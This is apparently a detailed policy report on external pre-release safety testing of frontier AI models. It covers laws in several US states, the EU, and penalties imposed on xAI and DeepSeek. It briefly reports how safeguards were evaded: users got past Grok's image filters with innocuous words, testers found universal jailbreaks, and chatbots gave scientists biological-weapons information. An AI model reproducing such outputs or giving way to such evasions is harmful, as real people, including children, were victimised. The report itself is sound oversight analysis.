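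GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were each probably the best open model for hacking when they came out. Their developers therefore can't argue that the releases added little danger because people could already download an equally capable model, though that would be a reasonable defence of a mid-ranking model. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released in most of 2025. Defenders use this interval to prepare, and each stronger open release can shorten it. Open models can also be cheap to misuse. One long attempt at the simulated corporate attack cost an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro and $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, although Opus got further.

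The argument also depends on someone doing the testing. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure new models late or skip them for lack of capacity. None of the evaluations described here include Mistral's models, although outsiders could have downloaded several of them.

Outsiders who test an open model may not make full use of their access to it. CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's trained refusals or test a version that lacked them, and UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested. Both sets of results are therefore likely to understate what a determined criminal could do. A developer could commission tests that remove refusals and try to get the model's best performance, with help from the engineers who built it, while it could still decide not to release the model.

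This argument doesn't apply to xAI's closed models, because outsiders who test the public service usually can't measure what a model can do without its refusals and filters. Ma and colleagues, for example, could measure how often Grok gave unsafe answers but not how much it knew about making weapons. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covered a comparison that was possible only because the institutes could test US models with the filters off, which requires access from the developer. A developer can also change a closed product without telling anyone, as LatchBio discovered with Grok 4.6, so even a good test may soon be out of date.

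### Flaws in models that outsiders had tested early

Some models have been released with serious flaws even after outside testing. Amazon researchers, for example, got around some of Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its launch, although government and private testers had tried extensively to break them before release.

The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised two years of testing by the institute. The institute could get around the safeguards of every system it tested, although the safeguards were improving and varied between companies.

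Testers sometimes find a problem that the company then fails to fix properly. In April 2026 the New York Times described conversations in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave scientists dangerous information about biological weapons. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) says that experts hired by AI companies documented several cases. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* says that one scientist thought the safety measures a company added afterwards were inadequate, but a confidentiality agreement kept him from naming the chatbot. Someone without a contract who found the same flaw in the public product could have named it.

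CAISI's 2025 tests found a large gap between DeepSeek and the US models (94% versus 8%), but comparing companies can't show how much of that gap is due to external testing before release. Nine outside organisations had tested GPT-5, for example, while DeepSeek had disclosed no outside testers for R1. But OpenAI and Anthropic also do extensive safety work of their own, which may account for most of the gap.

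A better way to judge early testing is to follow one product before and after a fix. For example, a much smaller share of HandshakeAI's repeated attacks on Meta AI succeeded after Meta changed the system. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 before launch, while OpenAI could still change the safeguards, but OpenAI released the model without waiting for the institute to confirm the fix.

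Early testers can also examine things the public never sees. CyberScoop reported that between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI safeguard prototypes, models with no guardrails, and access to internal safety monitors during work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. With that access, testers can look for the cause of a failure and check whether a proposed fix works. Someone testing Grok or Kimi after release can usually report only that the safeguards failed.

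## What does the law require of a developer that skips outside testing?

In the United States, a company can legally release a frontier model that no outsider has tested. California requires large developers to disclose how involved outside evaluators were, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. A developer can comply with these rules by reporting that nobody outside the company took part. Illinois will also require yearly audits from 2028, but the auditors won't have to test a model.

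The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. Developers that signed its code of practice promised to bring in independent evaluators, with two exceptions. China reviews chatbots before release, but its published rules mostly concern content.

### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day, but many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

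All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must report on outside evaluators. Affiliated companies' revenue counts towards that total, so xAI has to include SpaceX's. It is unclear whether DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Mistral pass both thresholds. A smaller company with a frontier model has to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

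A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it launches a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A model card can serve as the report.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
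| Statement on outside evaluators | Required | Required | Required, in machine-readable form |
| Outside test of the model | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

None of the laws defines a third-party evaluator or requires the developer to name one, so xAI's statement that unnamed evaluators had "corroborated" its hacking results for Grok 4.6 might be enough to comply. The Grok 4.5 card is harder to reconcile with SB 53. It came out several days after the model and doesn't mention outside safety testers, even though a developer has to report when outsiders had no involvement. But SB 53 applies to Grok 4.5 only if xAI used enough computing power to train it, and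 xAI may have published the required information elsewhere.

The disclosure rules also cover only a narrow set of catastrophic risks, those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Grok's sexualised images of real people fall outside this definition, so a developer probably would not have to disclose whether outsiders had tested for that problem.

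The maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be required to make the statement. California lawmakers had considered a maximum of $10 million before reducing it, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill.

### When a company's own promises become binding

Each state also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, though Illinois doesn't require one until 2028. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. New York requires more detail than the other two states, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). This requirement doesn't oblige a company to use third parties. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that a company can satisfy New York's law equally well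 with rigorous evaluators or with consultants who merely tick boxes.

Once a framework applies, the state can fine a large developer for breaking it. A company could therefore face a fine for skipping an outside test of a new model only if it had promised one. This gives developers a reason to keep their wording vague. For example, a breach of xAI's loosely worded framework would be hard to prove.

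A developer can also drop a promise, but it must then publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days, so the public can at least see that it has backed out.

All three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that claimed an outside test that never happened would probably break this rule. The rule is also a modest reason to give some weight to claims of testing by unnamed outsiders, since a false claim could now be expensive.

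Someone has to discover a violation before the state can act on it. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that without third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases. That seems right for breaches that leave no public trace. An outsider can't easily tell whether a company followed its internal testing procedure, though anyone can notice a missing model card.

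California's whistleblower protections help a little. They cover employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents, and a developer can't use a contract to stop those employees from reporting certain dangers to the authorities. The protections don't mention outside evaluators, who may know about the same dangers but work under confidentiality terms.

### What an Illinois auditor will check

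A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 also required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to an earlier California State Assembly analysis. The final law left out the audit requirement.

Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or within 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material at the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

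The auditor checks compliance with the law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. If a company promised outside tests in its framework, the auditor would have to check whether they took place. If the company promised none and accurately reported that none took place, it could pass the audit without anyone outside the company testing the model.

The audit could still be useful for a company that skips outside testing, because the auditor will at least have to examine whether the company ran the assessments it described and report on its internal controls.

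The independence rules are stricter for auditors than for outside testers. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI would therefore rule out Scale AI as its auditor. Meta could still count Scale AI as a third-party evaluator in its transparency report, because that part of the law has no such rule.

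A 2026 bill in the New York State Senate would have third parties verify that developers comply with their frameworks, but it is unclear whether the bill has advanced. The state office that administers the RAISE Act can also consider extra reporting requirements, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). It might ask for evaluators' names or details of their access.

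### The EU code and its two exceptions

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models and test them against attack, but the Act itself lets companies do this work internally.

The promise to use outside evaluators comes from the safety and security chapter of the voluntary code of practice. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* reports that outside evaluations must be in addition to the company's own tests. The promise stayed in the code despite earlier discussions about removing it, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

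According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a new model is exempt if it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, which depends partly on whether the two perform comparably on benchmarks. The exception makes sense for a small update, since repeating every test would add little. It should be much harder to use for a model that is clearly better at hacking or biology than its predecessor. A company that has never put a model through a compliant assessment would also have no model of its own for comparison.

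The other exception is for signatories that can't find a qualified evaluator. Even a large company might need it, since METR lacked the capacity to test GPT-5.5. The exception could become a loophole if a developer starts looking too late or offers terms that no serious evaluator would accept. xAI would have trouble using it convincingly because it found more than a dozen outside organisations to measure Grok 4.6's performance, though few of them specialise in safety.

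OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, declining those on transparency and copyright. The European Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included no Chinese developers.

Under the AI Act, a developer that hasn't signed the EU's code of practice, such as Meta, must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. It could try to show that its internal tests were good enough, or it could hire outside evaluators anyway, as Meta did for Muse Spark. It still has a legal duty to manage systemic risk, but it hasn't made the code's specific promise to use independent evaluators.

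The public may learn less from the EU's system than from the American laws. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce risks, but models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt. Mistral's silence about Mistral Large 3 therefore doesn't show that it broke its promise.

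The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, get access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaking the Act, so a signatory that ignored its promise about evaluators would not automatically be fined, but it would have a harder time showing that it had complied with the Act.

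### The federal order of June 2026

No US federal rule appears to require outside testing. President Trump's 2 June order, which set up a review of up to 30 days, gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

The title of Conner's article nevertheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. A company might reasonably hesitate to refuse the review after the export controls on Fable 5, but that pressure is political. A developer that launched without the review would not break the order. In October, it was still unclear which models the review covered.

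### A release in January 2027

Suppose a US company with $2 billion in annual revenue releases a closed model in California, New York, Illinois and the EU on 15 January 2027. The company trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and no outsider has tested it.

California requires the developer to publish a safety framework and, by launch, a transparency report. The developer could meet the requirement on outside evaluators with one sentence, such as "No third-party evaluators were involved in our assessments." It would still have to summarise its own assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. Omitting the disclosure about evaluators could lead to a fine of up to $1 million.

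The same report would probably satisfy New York law if the framework is detailed enough. The company must also keep a current disclosure statement filed with the state and pay its share of the cost of administering the law. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to list the company's owners, offices and contacts, but does not require it to mention testing. Failing to file the statement can cost the company $1,000 a day.

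In Illinois, the company needs a similar disclosure statement, but it is less clear whether it already owes a transparency report. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary written before the governor signed the bill, gives 2028 as the start of transparency reporting. The enacted text sets 2028 as the start date for the framework and the audit but gives no separate date for the report. A cautious company would publish a machine-readable version of its California summaries in January. It would not need an audit until 2028.

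**European Union.** If the company has signed the safety chapter, it needs to qualify for one of the two exceptions. A model far more capable than its predecessor probably wouldn't count as similarly safe, so the company would need evidence that it had looked for an evaluator and failed to find one. If it hasn't signed, it must be ready to convince the Commission that its internal testing was adequate. The maximum fine for breaching the Act would be $60 million, assuming its turnover equals its revenue. The Commission could also appoint its own experts to examine the model, but this outside test would come only after release.

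## Have customers, investors or governments penalised these developers?

Governments have acted against xAI and DeepSeek many times since the start of 2025, but none of the cases below is about a lack of external testing. Regulators pursued xAI mainly over sexualised images of real people, and DeepSeek over user data and national security. During the same period, xAI won a Pentagon contract and raised $20 billion.

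### How Grok came to produce the images

The most detailed official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which refers to Canada's privacy law for businesses. In July 2025 xAI introduced Grok Imagine, an image model better at keeping a real person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December it added a button to X that let users edit other people's pictures. Over the next few days, users got the public Grok account on X to turn photos of real people, including children, into sexual images. Some used innocuous words such as "paint" or "floss" to get past the filters.

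The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children. The commissioner did not endorse any figure, and xAI said it could not reliably count such images on its own app. Australia's online-safety regulator said in January that the child-related examples it had reviewed did not meet the country's legal threshold for child sexual abuse material, according to Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

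X and xAI told the commissioner that they learned of the problem on 28 December. They took more than ten days to introduce their main technical restrictions, a delay the commissioner considered too long.

The companies had assessed some of the risks beforehand, but not well. X had done a privacy assessment of an older image model but didn't extend it to Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI never separately assessed the public Grok account, where everyone in a thread can see the results, and it rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk. The commissioner concluded that strong safeguards at launch could probably have prevented the harm at comparable cost. This supports the view that more testing before release would have been worthwhile, though the commissioner criticised the companies' own assessments, not a failure to bring in outsiders.

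### Where the Grok cases stand

Indonesia and Malaysia reacted fastest, temporarily blocking Grok in January, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok Undressing Controversy* follows official responses in ten countries and the EU. The table lists the main cases as of early December 2026.

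| Authority | Ground | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Use of personal information without consent | Found a breach in June; unresolved at that point |
| European Commission | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Open since January |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | X's duties on illegal content | Open since January; no provisional finding by mid-October |
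| Ireland's data regulator | Privacy | Opened an investigation; outcome unclear |
| Paris prosecutor | Several alleged crimes, some involving Grok's output | With investigating judges since May |
| Virginia and Oregon | Consumer protection | Sued on 23 November |

Canada's case comes closest to a demand for outside testing. The commissioner asked X and xAI to have a qualified independent third party audit Grok's safeguards every year until the problem is fully resolved. The companies agreed and promised quarterly reports with statistics, but they disputed the commissioner's findings and refused to suspend Grok Imagine in the meantime. The commissioner can't impose fines or force a company to change its policies, according to American Bazaar's *Canada says xAI’s Grok broke privacy law over deepfake images* (2026), so the audits depend on xAI keeping its promise. They will cover only sexualised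 deepfakes, in a product that is already public.

The EU case deals most directly with what a company did before release. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), one question is whether X should have submitted a risk assessment before adding Grok features that had a critical impact on the platform's risks. X's own staff could have written that assessment, so even a fine on this ground would not penalise X for skipping outside tests. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), Suzanne Vergnolle finds that X's three annual risk reports never mention Grok and argues that the outcome of the case will show whether the law works. The case was still undecided when she published this commentary on 3 December.

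The EU fined X €120 million in late 2025. The fine concerned X's blue checkmarks, which regulators considered deceptive (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*), and was unrelated to Grok's images. The US Justice Department has since backed X's attempt to have the decision annulled.

In Britain, Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, so its case is against X as a platform. Ofcom then did its own external testing of Grok, using its own accounts on X in February and March, after the harm had occurred. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) puts the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to have X blocked. In October it narrowed the case to duties on illegal content, including X's duty to assess the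 risks properly.

The French case is criminal and covers much more than images. The Paris public prosecutor's office listed alleged offences that include complicity in distributing sexual images of minors, sharing AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent, unlawful data collection, and Grok's denial of crimes against humanity (Parquet de Paris, 2026). Prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning in April, but he did not appear, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The prosecutors want judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. In late August, one of the prosecutors was still calling for this in Musk's case (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk*). A formal investigation is a step towards a possible trial and does not establish guilt.

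The newest cases, brought by the US states of Virginia and Oregon, are the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Virginia accuses SpaceX, X and xAI of misleading millions of residents about Grok's safeguards and is seeking up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*). For a hypothetical 10,000 violations, the maximum would be $25 million. SpaceX responded that the users who made the images had deliberately broken its terms and worked hard to get around its safeguards (Bearing Drift, 2026, *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX*).

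A claim that a company misled its customers depends on what the company told them. A state has a weaker case against a developer that makes no promises about testing, so this kind of lawsuit could be as likely to keep developers silent about testing as to make them do it. Vergnolle cites a private lawsuit based on a different claim, that xAI failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". If courts accepted that reasoning, a plaintiff might later argue that outside testing is part of the industry standard, since several of xAI's competitors use it.

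In response to the scandal, xAI restricted who could make images with Grok, improved its filters and began checking social media for violations. But in the January changes it blocked some images of people in revealing clothing only where they were illegal, which suggests that xAI cared more about the law than about general disapproval. X told the Canadian commissioner that its early measures had cut violations by about half. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still available on the platform.

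### The bans on DeepSeek

Several governments restricted DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data after the company argued that European law didn't apply to it. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended in February. Taiwan and Australia banned DeepSeek from government systems on security grounds, and Texas banned it from state devices.

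The main concerns behind these early bans were what data DeepSeek collected from users and whether the Chinese government could obtain it. An evaluator's test of whether R1 could help someone make a weapon would not have resolved either concern. CAISI's finding that a common jailbreak usually worked on DeepSeek's models could not have prompted the bans, because CAISI published it more than seven months after R1's release.

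The South Korean case shows that DeepSeek will change its practice when a regulator makes a specific demand. The company admitted that it had given too little attention to Korean privacy law and revised its privacy policy, and the app was available again by the end of April 2025. DeepSeek didn't start naming outside safety testers, but the regulator hadn't asked for that.

Bans on DeepSeek's app also do little to limit the spread of its models, because companies can download the weights and run them on their own servers. Doing so sends no data to China, which removes the main privacy objection. The models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which these bans did not address.

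### Government contracts for Grok

On 14 July 2025, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic and Google. It had already signed a similar one with OpenAI. xAI had released Grok 4 without a model card five days earlier, and about a week before the announcement, Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X. The department offered all four companies the same maximum, though Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed far more about outside testing than xAI.

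These figures are ceilings, so they don't show how much xAI earned. The contract is good evidence that the missing card didn't block a sale. But it doesn't show that the Pentagon considered outside testing unimportant, because officials had presumably chosen the companies before Grok 4 came out, and the military can run its own tests on models it buys.

In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US agencies, agreed to offer them Grok for 42 cents per agency for 18 months. At that price, the deal mainly gave xAI access to government customers rather than revenue. If an agency chose Grok because it was almost free, its choice is weak evidence of how much it valued safety testing.

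On 12 January 2026, after the image scandal had begun and on the day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Grok would operate inside the Pentagon's networks. This is stronger evidence that the scandal did not deter xAI's most important government customer. Musk's relationship with the administration may explain some of that tolerance, and a foreign company with the same record might not have received it.

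In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies buying language models to obtain basic documents such as model cards, but these documents don't always show whether a model's safety was tested externally. An agency could obtain the card for Grok 4.5, for example, without learning whether anyone outside the developer had tested the model's safety.

### Western companies that use Chinese models

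Private companies have also bought or downloaded models with little or no outside testing on record. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent and called the model good, fast and cheap. At the time, Alibaba had disclosed no outside safety test of its flagship model.

Airbnb's choice can be reasonable, because a customer service agent has little use for knowledge of viruses, and Airbnb can add its own filters and test the finished product. Such a buyer cares more about whether the agent can be hijacked, and even for that risk it may prefer a test of its own system to a developer's report on the model alone.

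Open weights also separate the companies that benefit from a model from the people it might harm. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to break into a hospital's network, a travel company using the same model loses nothing. The travel company's purchasing decisions therefore give the developer little reason to commission tests for that risk.

It is unclear how often private buyers ask developers for outside test results, because large customers can ask confidentially and a developer that loses a sale over its answer has no reason to announce it. xAI seems to expect buyers to care more about performance, since nearly all the partners it named in the Grok 4.6 card had measured the model's performance.

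### Investors and the SpaceX listing

xAI did not lose access to capital over the image scandal. On 6 January 2026, with the scandal near its height, the company announced that it had raised $20 billion, against a target of $15 billion. SpaceX became the parent of xAI's holding company on 2 February and listed its shares on the stock market in June.

The January announcement is weaker evidence than its timing suggests, because investors had probably agreed to most of the terms before the new editing button appeared. The SpaceX deal doesn't show what an independent buyer would have paid for xAI after the scandal, because Musk controlled both companies.

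French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to raise X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites. The suspicion is unproven, but if the attention brought in users and investors, the scandal could have helped the company in the short run and led to legal costs later.

Since SpaceX's listing, people who bought its shares mainly for rockets and satellite internet may also help pay for Grok's failures, because Virginia sued SpaceX as well as xAI. US law requires a company selling shares to disclose material risks in its prospectus. A warning there about AI safety or lawsuits shows that the company's lawyers recognised a risk. Evidence that investors penalised the company would have to show that buyers paid less for the shares because of that risk.

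The usual way to look for such an effect is an event study. A researcher estimates how a share would have moved given the rest of the market, then compares this with what happened after the news:

*abnormal return = actual return − expected return*

This method can't measure how public investors reacted to the January scandal, because neither xAI nor SpaceX had publicly traded shares. It could measure the reaction to the November lawsuits, but SpaceX's size would hide much of the effect. The February deal reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion and the rest of SpaceX at $1 trillion. At those values, news that wiped out 10% of xAI's value would lower the combined company's value by only 2%, which is easy to confuse with the effect of news about a rocket launch. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a study or whether a credit rating agency has marked SpaceX down over Grok.

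Even a clear drop would reflect the expected cost of the lawsuits over images, so it would not show that investors wanted xAI to hire outside testers.

### Criticism and low grades

xAI published its model cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4.5 late. Public criticism may have made it publish them sooner than it otherwise would have, though California's disclosure law may better explain the timing of the Grok 4.5 card. The criticism of Grok 4 did not lead xAI to name the outside tester it mentioned in that model's card.

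Low grades in the AI Safety Index seem to have had little effect on xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. A company could have raised its grade with little effort by answering the index's survey, but none of the four answered it in 2026.

Critics may have contributed to Meta's improvement between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, but their influence cannot be separated from that of the other changes at the company that year.

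### Why a penalty for skipping tests is hard to see

Outside testing could matter a lot to customers without being visible in sales figures, because other factors also affect their choices. A bank that chooses Claude over Kimi may want a model with more outside testing, but it may also think Claude writes better code, have a policy against Chinese suppliers, or prefer a company it can sue in an American court. Kimi is free to download, which is a reason to choose it instead.

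Comparing Grok releases with one another keeps the owner and country the same. If buyers cared strongly about outside safety testing, sales might dip for Grok 4.5, whose model card mentions none, and recover for Grok 4.6. But the models also differed in ability, and few customers would have known about the change in disclosure.

Government actions are also hard to interpret. xAI received a contract although it had named no testers. Anthropic faced a severe penalty over Claude Fable 5, which outsiders had tested at length, but the order concerned access by foreign nationals.

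### Has xAI paid for its approach to testing?

The best argument that developers have been penalised for skipping outside tests starts with xAI's image scandal. Outsiders could have found the problem with ordinary requests, and fixing it before launch would have spared xAI at least some of the investigations and lawsuits. On this view, a developer that skips outside tests saves a little money now but risks much larger costs later. The UK and EU cases could still lead to such costs. xAI's later model cards are also consistent with this view. Three months after the scandal, xAI described more outside safety work for Grok 4.20 than for any earlier model, and in September it promised more third-party evaluations.

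However, the outside safety work that xAI has described since then covers hacking, deception, refusals of dangerous requests and biology, with no mention of sexualised images. If xAI had been reacting mainly to the scandal, it would have had good reason to bring in testers for sexualised images, but there was little public sign that it planned to until the Canadian commissioner asked for yearly audits. Its agreement with CAISI, its preparations for the listing and the new state laws are at least as plausible as reasons for the other tests.

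The contracts and investment are stronger evidence about the past. xAI raised more money than it had sought, and the Pentagon moved to bring Grok onto its networks while other governments were investigating it. xAI and DeepSeek were penalised over specific problems, and responded to those problems by restricting image tools or rewriting a privacy policy. Neither company has yet been told to let outsiders test a model before release or face a fine or the loss of a contract.

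## Do leaders' views on AI risk explain who tests?

Developers face little outside pressure to have models tested before release, so the decision rests mostly with the people who run each company. Some of them fear advanced AI far more than others do, which could explain why some developers use outside testers and others don't. If so, developers whose leaders think advanced AI could be catastrophic would give outsiders more access to models before release.

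Leaders' beliefs about AI risk and the access that outside testers actually had are both hard to observe, so this section has to rely on leaders' public statements and on disclosed tests.

### What leaders have said and what their companies disclosed

The Future of Life Institute collected most of the statements in the table from interviews, essays and speeches. The last column describes the flagship model the institute examined in mid-2026. The "2023 statement" is a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority.

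| Developer | What its leader has said or done | Outside testing on record |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei: 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (2025) | One named tester, with findings |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman: signed the 2023 statement; said in 2025 that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "manageable" | Five named testers, with findings |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis: signed the 2023 statement; said in 2025 that it was unclear "how controllable" superintelligence would be | Three named testers, with findings |
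| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg: focuses more on present-day risks (2024). Alexandr Wang: superintelligence could help rogue actors make bioweapons (2025) | Several named testers, with findings |
| xAI | Elon Musk: AI "could kill us all" (April 2026) | Silence |
| Z.ai | Zhang Peng: signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe (October 2025) | None commissioned |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch: warnings of extreme risk are often "distraction tactics" (February 2026) | Silence |
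| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng: rarely speaks in public | Silence |
| Alibaba | Leaders rarely discuss the subject | Silence |

It is unclear what Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, thinks about catastrophic risk. The company says it aims not to push hacking ability beyond the existing frontier, which suggests that someone there takes at least one severe danger seriously.

Liang's silence is weak evidence of what he believes. Beijing told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, according to a 2025 Reuters report that the Institute cites. Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, said at a state-backed conference that he was pessimistic about AI's overall effect on society, but he was talking mainly about its effect on work.

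Leaving out DeepSeek and Alibaba, five companies have a leader who has expressed serious concern about AI risk: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai. Three of these five (60%) named outside testers. Meta and Mistral have more sceptical chief executives, and one of the two (50%), Meta, named outside testers. With so few companies, this difference does not show a pattern. The result also depends on how Meta is classified. If Wang's views count instead of Zuckerberg's, four of the six companies with a concerned leader named outside testers, while Mistral, the only company left in the sceptical group, did not.

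Amodei and Mensch fit the hypothesis best. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for outside evaluators to get "ongoing, employee-like access" to leading companies' models and training. Legum thought Amodei's proposals were fairly toothless, but Anthropic had already let an evaluator from METR work inside the company for three weeks. Mensch said in 2024 that talk of artificial general intelligence "is about creating God", and that as an atheist he didn't believe in it. Mistral discloses no outside tests, as the hypothesis predicts, although a smaller company might disclose none for other reasons.

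Among the companies that name their testers, Anthropic has the most worried leader but named one tester, while OpenAI named five. The number of testers is a crude measure, since one institute with good access can learn more than several firms without it. But Altman's record also suggests that testing doesn't closely follow a leader's views. In 2023 he asked the US Senate for federal licensing and external audits. In 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, but OpenAI kept using outside testers.

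### Musk's warnings

Musk is the hardest case for the hypothesis. In 2014, nine years before he founded xAI, he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat". Fortune (2024) reported his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad". In April 2026 he repeated the warning under oath in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. The judge eventually told him not to mention extinction again, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*.

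Yet xAI has rarely identified the outsiders who tested Grok for safety, and for some models it has mentioned none. During the trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked Musk whether he knew anything about OpenAI's "safety card", meaning its system card. Musk replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" xAI had published its own card for Grok 4.20 three weeks earlier. Musk may have been joking, and Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) treated the answer as trolling, so it is weak evidence that he doesn't know what his company publishes.

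Musk is not a clear counterexample, because the hypothesis is about how much access developers give outside testers, not how much they disclose. xAI claims it gave unnamed testers a helpful-only version of Grok 4 for more than five weeks. The most access OpenAI reported giving outsiders for GPT-5.5 was also a helpful-only model, and no outsider had continuous access for more than three weeks. If xAI's unverified claim is true, Musk fits the hypothesis, at least for Grok 4.

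### Whose views count at Meta and Google?

Meta said nothing about external testing of Llama 4 but published outsiders' findings on Muse Spark. Mark Zuckerberg was chief executive both times, and nothing in the record shows that he became more worried about AI risk in between. In 2024 he described deception by AI models as a longer-term, theoretical risk, though he accepted that worrying about bioweapons "makes a lot of sense".

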